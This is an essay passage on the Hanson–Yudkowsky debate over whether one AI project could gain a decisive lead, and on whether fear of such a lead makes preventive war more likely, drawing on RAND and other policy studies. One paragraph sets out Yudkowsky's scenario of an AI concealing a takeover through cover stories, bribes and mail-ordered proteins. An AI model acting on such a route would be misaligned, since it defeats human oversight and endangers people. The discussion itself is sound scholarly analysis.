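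Yudkowsky expected such speed because AI would use each improvement to help make the next. He illustrated this with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double about every 18 months. If the chip designers ran on the latest chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine and the one after that four and a half. The total approaches 36 months, so on paper computing power becomes infinite in three years. Yudkowsky said this would not happen, since physics sets limits, but he thought self-improvement would almost always either stall or explode, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

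Shulman's equation is less restrictive. Steady doubling requires e to grow in proportion to s. But if e grows in proportion to s raised to any power between zero and one, knowledge still grows indefinitely without exploding, though at a falling percentage rate.

Hanson replied that economies are full of such loops. Better transport allows a more specialized economy, which can produce better transport, yet growth does not run away. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" he imagined a firm that finds many models in which its sales explode and argues that even a 0.1 percent chance of billions in profit makes it a great investment. Such an explosion is possible, but very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Yudkowsky cited Microsoft and Google as examples of ones that did. Hanson did not deny that explosions sometimes happen, but said that finding a model with one in it is little evidence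 that one will happen.

Hanson expected growth to speed up greatly, because he saw three sudden jumps in the growth rate in human history. His best guess for the next growth mode was a world economy that doubled about every month. If one project entered that mode alone, six months before everyone else, it would double six times and become 64 times as large. Under these assumptions, a short lead is safe only if the leader also needs other people, so that the growth spreads.

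That was the point of "Dreams of Autarky", his essay on why futurists overrate self-sufficiency. Hanson told Yudkowsky in a discussion of the essay that different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another. In "Whither Manufacturing?" he added that large plants are often cheaper because output grows with a plant's volume, while the cost of its machinery tends to grow with its surface area. By that rule, a plant with eight times the output costs only four times as much. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so nobody can tell in advance whether large or small plants will win.

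Hanson argued that the more manufacturing depends on inputs from elsewhere, the harder it is for an AI to build the equipment for a takeover without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent cover stories and pay bribes. It could also order proteins by mail, since living cells already contain general-purpose molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, because a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

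### A line of retreat

Yudkowsky wondered whether Hanson resisted the idea of a sudden lead because he could see nothing good coming after it. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked Hanson for his "line of retreat". This is a plan made in advance for what to do if an opponent turns out to be right, and someone without one has a motive not to be persuaded.

Yudkowsky thought the frightening world was the one without a singleton. He argued that if many powers can attack one another, they must spend huge resources on defense and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, colonizers will burn the cosmic commons, and the fastest will crowd out everyone else. He noted that Hanson had described these dangers in his own papers.

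Yudkowsky had his own fallback plan in case minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over. He would try to have ems set up a constitutional system under majority control to stop their descendants from using up the commons.

Hanson first answered that in a total war he would fight. Yudkowsky compared this to a theist's promise to ignore the void in his heart if there were no God, and suggested that Hanson might at least favor regulations to slow AI while people worked on enhancing human intelligence. Hanson then pointed to "Stuck In Throat", where he had accepted the last step of Yudkowsky's reasoning, that if an AI really could take over that suddenly and nobody could prevent all other attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a friendly one.

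Hanson had warned that belief in a winner-take-all technology makes people race, and his own line of retreat, if he had held that belief, was to race too. The condition about preventing other attempts matters because effective inspections could remove the reason to race.

Miller thought the two men might both be right about different periods. Hanson was saying that no group would dominate soon after the first ems, and Yudkowsky was talking about the moment when minds start to improve themselves. The views conflict only if that moment comes soon after the first ems.

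### Hanson's later views and the AI that arrived

Hanson still sees the change as economy-wide. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying AI is the most likely cause of the next jump in economic growth, perhaps in the form of ems. He expects the transition to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems with an AI's goals. But he also thinks another jump, to still faster growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two. A lead of a few months would be worth much more after that second jump.

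Hanson has also doubted that the change is close. Notes from his conversation with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, record his view that researchers could not yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve. On the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, guests Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said that Hanson likes to extrapolate from the very small share of the economy that AI has automated, which suggests that full automation will take centuries, but they disagreed with him. These views concern when the transition will start and how long it will last. Hanson could be wrong about the date and still be right that no single project will win everything.

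The way AI has developed since 2008 gives better evidence on whether one project could keep a lead. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with different designs could not trade what they learned, so one AI's improvements would not spread to the others. Even two copies of one program that saw the same apple would form their own concepts of it, and their thoughts would be "written in a different language". In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many different forms and then converge on a few standards, and that groups who share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

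Hanson was right about convergence, since most large language models now use variants of one design, the transformer. Developers can sometimes merge models that started from the same trained network by averaging their internal numbers, and they can attach an image system to a language model. But they still cannot simply transfer what one model has learned to another that was trained separately, and they often retrain from the beginning, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

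But developers who are behind can learn from a leader without copying its internal representations. They can read its published methods or train their own models on its outputs, as hobbyists did when they used text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA. Both methods depend on what the leader releases. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use can still learn from everyone else's published work while giving away much less. This is very close to the withdrawal that Yudkowsky described in his landscape with cliffs. Comparing only the models on sale would then understate that developer's lead.

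Both men made mistakes about what AI would need. Yudkowsky suspected that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Progress has instead taken enormous amounts of computing power, which makes it harder for a small, unnoticed project to overtake everyone. It also gives an advantage to whoever controls the most hardware, as in Shulman's model.

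Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models learned mostly from raw text, though that text is a large part of "the vast human content heritage" that he said an AI would have to inherit. He also wrote that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a human in conversation. Yudkowsky did better on this point, because he expected that an AI able to do a job like biology research could also learn many other jobs, and single general models now work across many fields.

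The largest remaining uncertainty is how much of AI research AI can do. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that automating one step of a process brings only a marginal gain while people still do the others. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. If AI did 99 percent, it would go a hundred times as fast. During a six-month lead over rivals without such help, a developer would do the equivalent of five years of ordinary research in the first case and fifty in the second.

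## Does fear of a decisive AI lead make war more likely?

A rival that saw a developer doing fifty years of research in six months might try to stop it before the six months were over. A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to become stronger later, and a preemptive war because it thinks it is about to be attacked. The defense analyst Karl Mueller writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. The fear with AI is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals.

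In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing holds it to the promise once it is strong. A declining rival that understands this may prefer to fight while it can still win. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as the standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

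Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. Either can start a war, in which each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 90 percent chance of winning this year but only a 10 percent chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year it could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so the rising state will give it nothing. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now. Both states would prefer a deal in which the declining one took 100 this year and 75 next year, since it would get 175 and the rising state would get 25 instead of the 10 it can expect from war. But next year the rising state will have no reason to hand over the 75.

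The declining state gains by fighting now only if the shift in power is large compared with the cost of war. If its chance of winning falls only from 70 percent to 50, it gets 130 by fighting now and can get 140 by waiting. If the original odds hold but war costs each side 100, it gets only 80 by fighting now and can get 100 by waiting.

Unlike Hanson's total war, the commitment problem can lead to war even if nobody believes the enemy is bent on total victory and nobody is mistaken. The rising state may be peaceful today, and everyone may know it. But the declining state may also expect a shift in power that never comes. Suppose it is unsure whether the shift will happen, and its chance of winning a war will stay at 90 percent if it doesn't. It then does better to fight whenever it puts the chance of the shift above 12.5 percent, even if the shift would never have happened. Talk that exaggerates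 a technology's power could therefore start a war without convincing either side that the other wants total victory.

### 1914 and the American atomic monopoly

Stephen Van Evera argued in a 1984 article that a similar illusion, which he called the "cult of the offensive", helped cause the First World War. He wrote that European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways favored the defender, as trench warfare soon showed. But leaders who expected a quick offensive to succeed thought that mobilizing first would be a great advantage and falling behind would be deadly. German generals expected Russia to complete a large military buildup by about 1917, and some of them wanted to fight before then. In Van Evera's account, the false faith in attack made this shift in power look much more dangerous than it was.

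Scott Sagan replied in 1986 that the offensive plans also had political causes. A state with an ally to protect needed an offensive plan even if defense was easier, because if Russia had been unable to attack Germany, the Germans could have defeated France first and then turned east. Keir Lieber argued in 2007, from newer historical research, that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. If Lieber is right, a better understanding of machine guns would not have kept the peace, because Germany would still have feared Russia or wanted to dominate Europe.

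The United States faced a large shift of this kind after 1945 and did not attack. It alone had atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 1949. John von Neumann, whose support for a first strike Miller had mentioned to Hanson, expected war with the Soviet Union. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life*, he asked why the Americans should not bomb the Soviets today if they were going to do it tomorrow. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell also proposed preventive strikes, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, though it did not do so.

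The American nuclear monopoly was a smaller advantage than it seemed. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb around 1953, so there seemed to be time. Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong.

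So an expected loss of power does not always lead to war, even when influential people argue for one. But the Americans were about to lose only an advantage and would remain independent. A state that expected a rival's AI to leave it helpless would have a stronger motive for war than Truman had.

### Would a bid for superintelligence provoke an attack?

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examined the case for an American crash program to build it first. For the sake of argument, they accepted the case's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see the American program as a threat to their existence and might risk a limited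 war to stop it, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack, but it would be preventive by the definitions above.

They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep the program secret, but the program's energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing. The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions. We can't use it to judge how likely war is, because that depends on whether governments accept them.

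Katzke and Futerman also deny that such a race has to be a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to have these last two numbers the wrong way round.) With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is more than 89 percent sure that its rival will. They set the lone racer's payoff low because they think racing alone would risk war, tyranny at home and loss of control of the AI. The result depends on this choice. A leader who worried less about these dangers might put the payoff above 10, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

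Hendrycks and his coauthors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, also expect a bid for dominance to provoke an attack, but they hope the threat of attack will keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project could first spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training data or software. If that failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Hendrycks and his coauthors think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

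The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes that such threats are credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack. Mueller argues that threats of retaliation would do little to prevent some kinds of sabotage. These would take so few resources that they might be worth trying even with a tiny chance of success, and the victim might never prove who was responsible. Small, deniable attacks therefore look more likely than a planned war, though one could still escalate into a war that neither side had chosen.

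Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the arguments on both sides in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

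The first of these reasons for doubt is already getting weaker. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and leaders who believe that will not treat a rival's lead as science fiction.

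Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify an attack. In his chapter of the Kreps collection, he argues that a nuclear-armed state could protect its ability to retaliate by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, moving its weapons around or even smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country. An attacker would have to get a great many things right in an operation it could never rehearse. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If this is right, even an enormous economic lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. But as Mueller argues in the same volume, leaders will act on their own beliefs about AI, which may be quite different from Fearon's.

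In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) listed the factors that affect the risk of preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about the side that is behind, whereas this finding suggests more concern about the leader, the side von Neumann was on. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons.

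Wargames have given mixed results. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential* seem to have been calmer. They heard that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that a leading American company claimed to have reached it. They focused on tracking AI developments at home and abroad and on building a government that could keep up. The difference may come from the scenarios, since players whose own side has just succeeded have less reason to be desperate. Also, no player in either game had to fear real nuclear retaliation.

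### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to build superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his plan for avoiding a war over it. Under this plan, once the United States is clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal that includes a guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs. The commitment problem is a direct objection to this plan, because China would be relying on a promise that the United States would soon be strong enough to break. If Chinese leaders foresee this, they have a reason to act before the American lead becomes clear.

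Patell and Guest looked for promises that would be easier to believe, using research on how states make credible commitments. They call the outcome rivals fear most "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Good behavior today proves little, since a far stronger United States would face different temptations and might have different leaders. Public promises are also weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. The United States could instead make trampling difficult or impossible for itself, even if it later wanted to do it, but some of the measures Patell and Guest discuss depend on technology that does not exist.

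They admit that reassurance would be very hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Real rivals will be less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it to trample them. Suppose a rival thinks each of these three things is 60 percent likely, given the ones before it. The chance of being trampled is then about 22 percent, well above the 12.5 percent at which the declining state in the earlier example chose war. Partial reassurance can still work, because halving only the last probability would lower the overall chance to about 11 percent, and the rival would wait.

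Reassuring a rival can also conflict with defense. Mueller points out that a country cannot make its data centers both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also makes the rival more capable. Some precautions avoid this problem, such as spreading AI work over many sites so that no single attack can cripple it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends more resilience of this kind and puts avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race.

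An agreement not to build superintelligence would remove the need for such promises, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps collection, are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in general, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and inspections close enough to separate them would expose military and industrial secrets. Shulman's treaties also rely on inspections, so they would face the same difficulty.

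### Does talk of a race add to the danger?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. It encourages people to neglect safety, makes it harder for rivals to talk to each other, and may start a real race. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs likewise argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe AI, though this is a warning more about accidents than about war.

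Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to China. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing. Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may gain from exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues add that if the story takes hold, China may feel forced to race after all. This is plausible, but they do not show that race talk has already changed Chinese policy. Such talk can also raise budgets without bringing two countries any closer to war, as the alarm over Japan's computers did in the 1980s.

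Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, criticizes the race story for a different reason in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), where he says he thinks there is no single finish line. The United States has the best models and about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, against around 10 percent for China. But China may do better at spreading cheaper models around the world and putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl expects each country to lead in some areas.

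Kahl accepts that the two countries are rivals, and in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre count at least five separate AI races between them. Hendrycks and colleagues go further, saying that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance and that voluntary pauses cannot change this. Refusing to say "race" would not remove that motive. But Kahl does not expect a sudden, decisive shift in power, so governments that shared his view could compete hard for decades without much reason for a preventive war.

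People who think a decisive lead is possible may therefore make war more likely by saying so. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the RAND research on preventive attack that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI (Clark, 2025). He asked whether it was then better to explain such AI to policymakers or to say little and hope that the technology would bring stability when it arrived. He thought the natural answer, that people should be told, was not "ironclad". But saying little is also risky, because a government that has never discussed the danger cannot prepare the reassurances that might reduce it.

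More practically, Mueller urges a country that is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do for its military while its rival feels insecure. Hanson gave similar advice about careless talk, but he was worried about claims of hostile intent rather than claims of power. Mueller concedes that the American government has little influence over claims about AGI. AI companies have strong reasons to make dramatic claims because these attract investment.

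The American government does not always act as if it were in a race. Its July 2025 action plan was titled "Winning the AI Race", but Kahl notes in Foreign Affairs that in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Rendall and colleagues treat such decisions as evidence of this inconsistency. But Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions, so the slogan may alarm China more than the chip sales reassure it.
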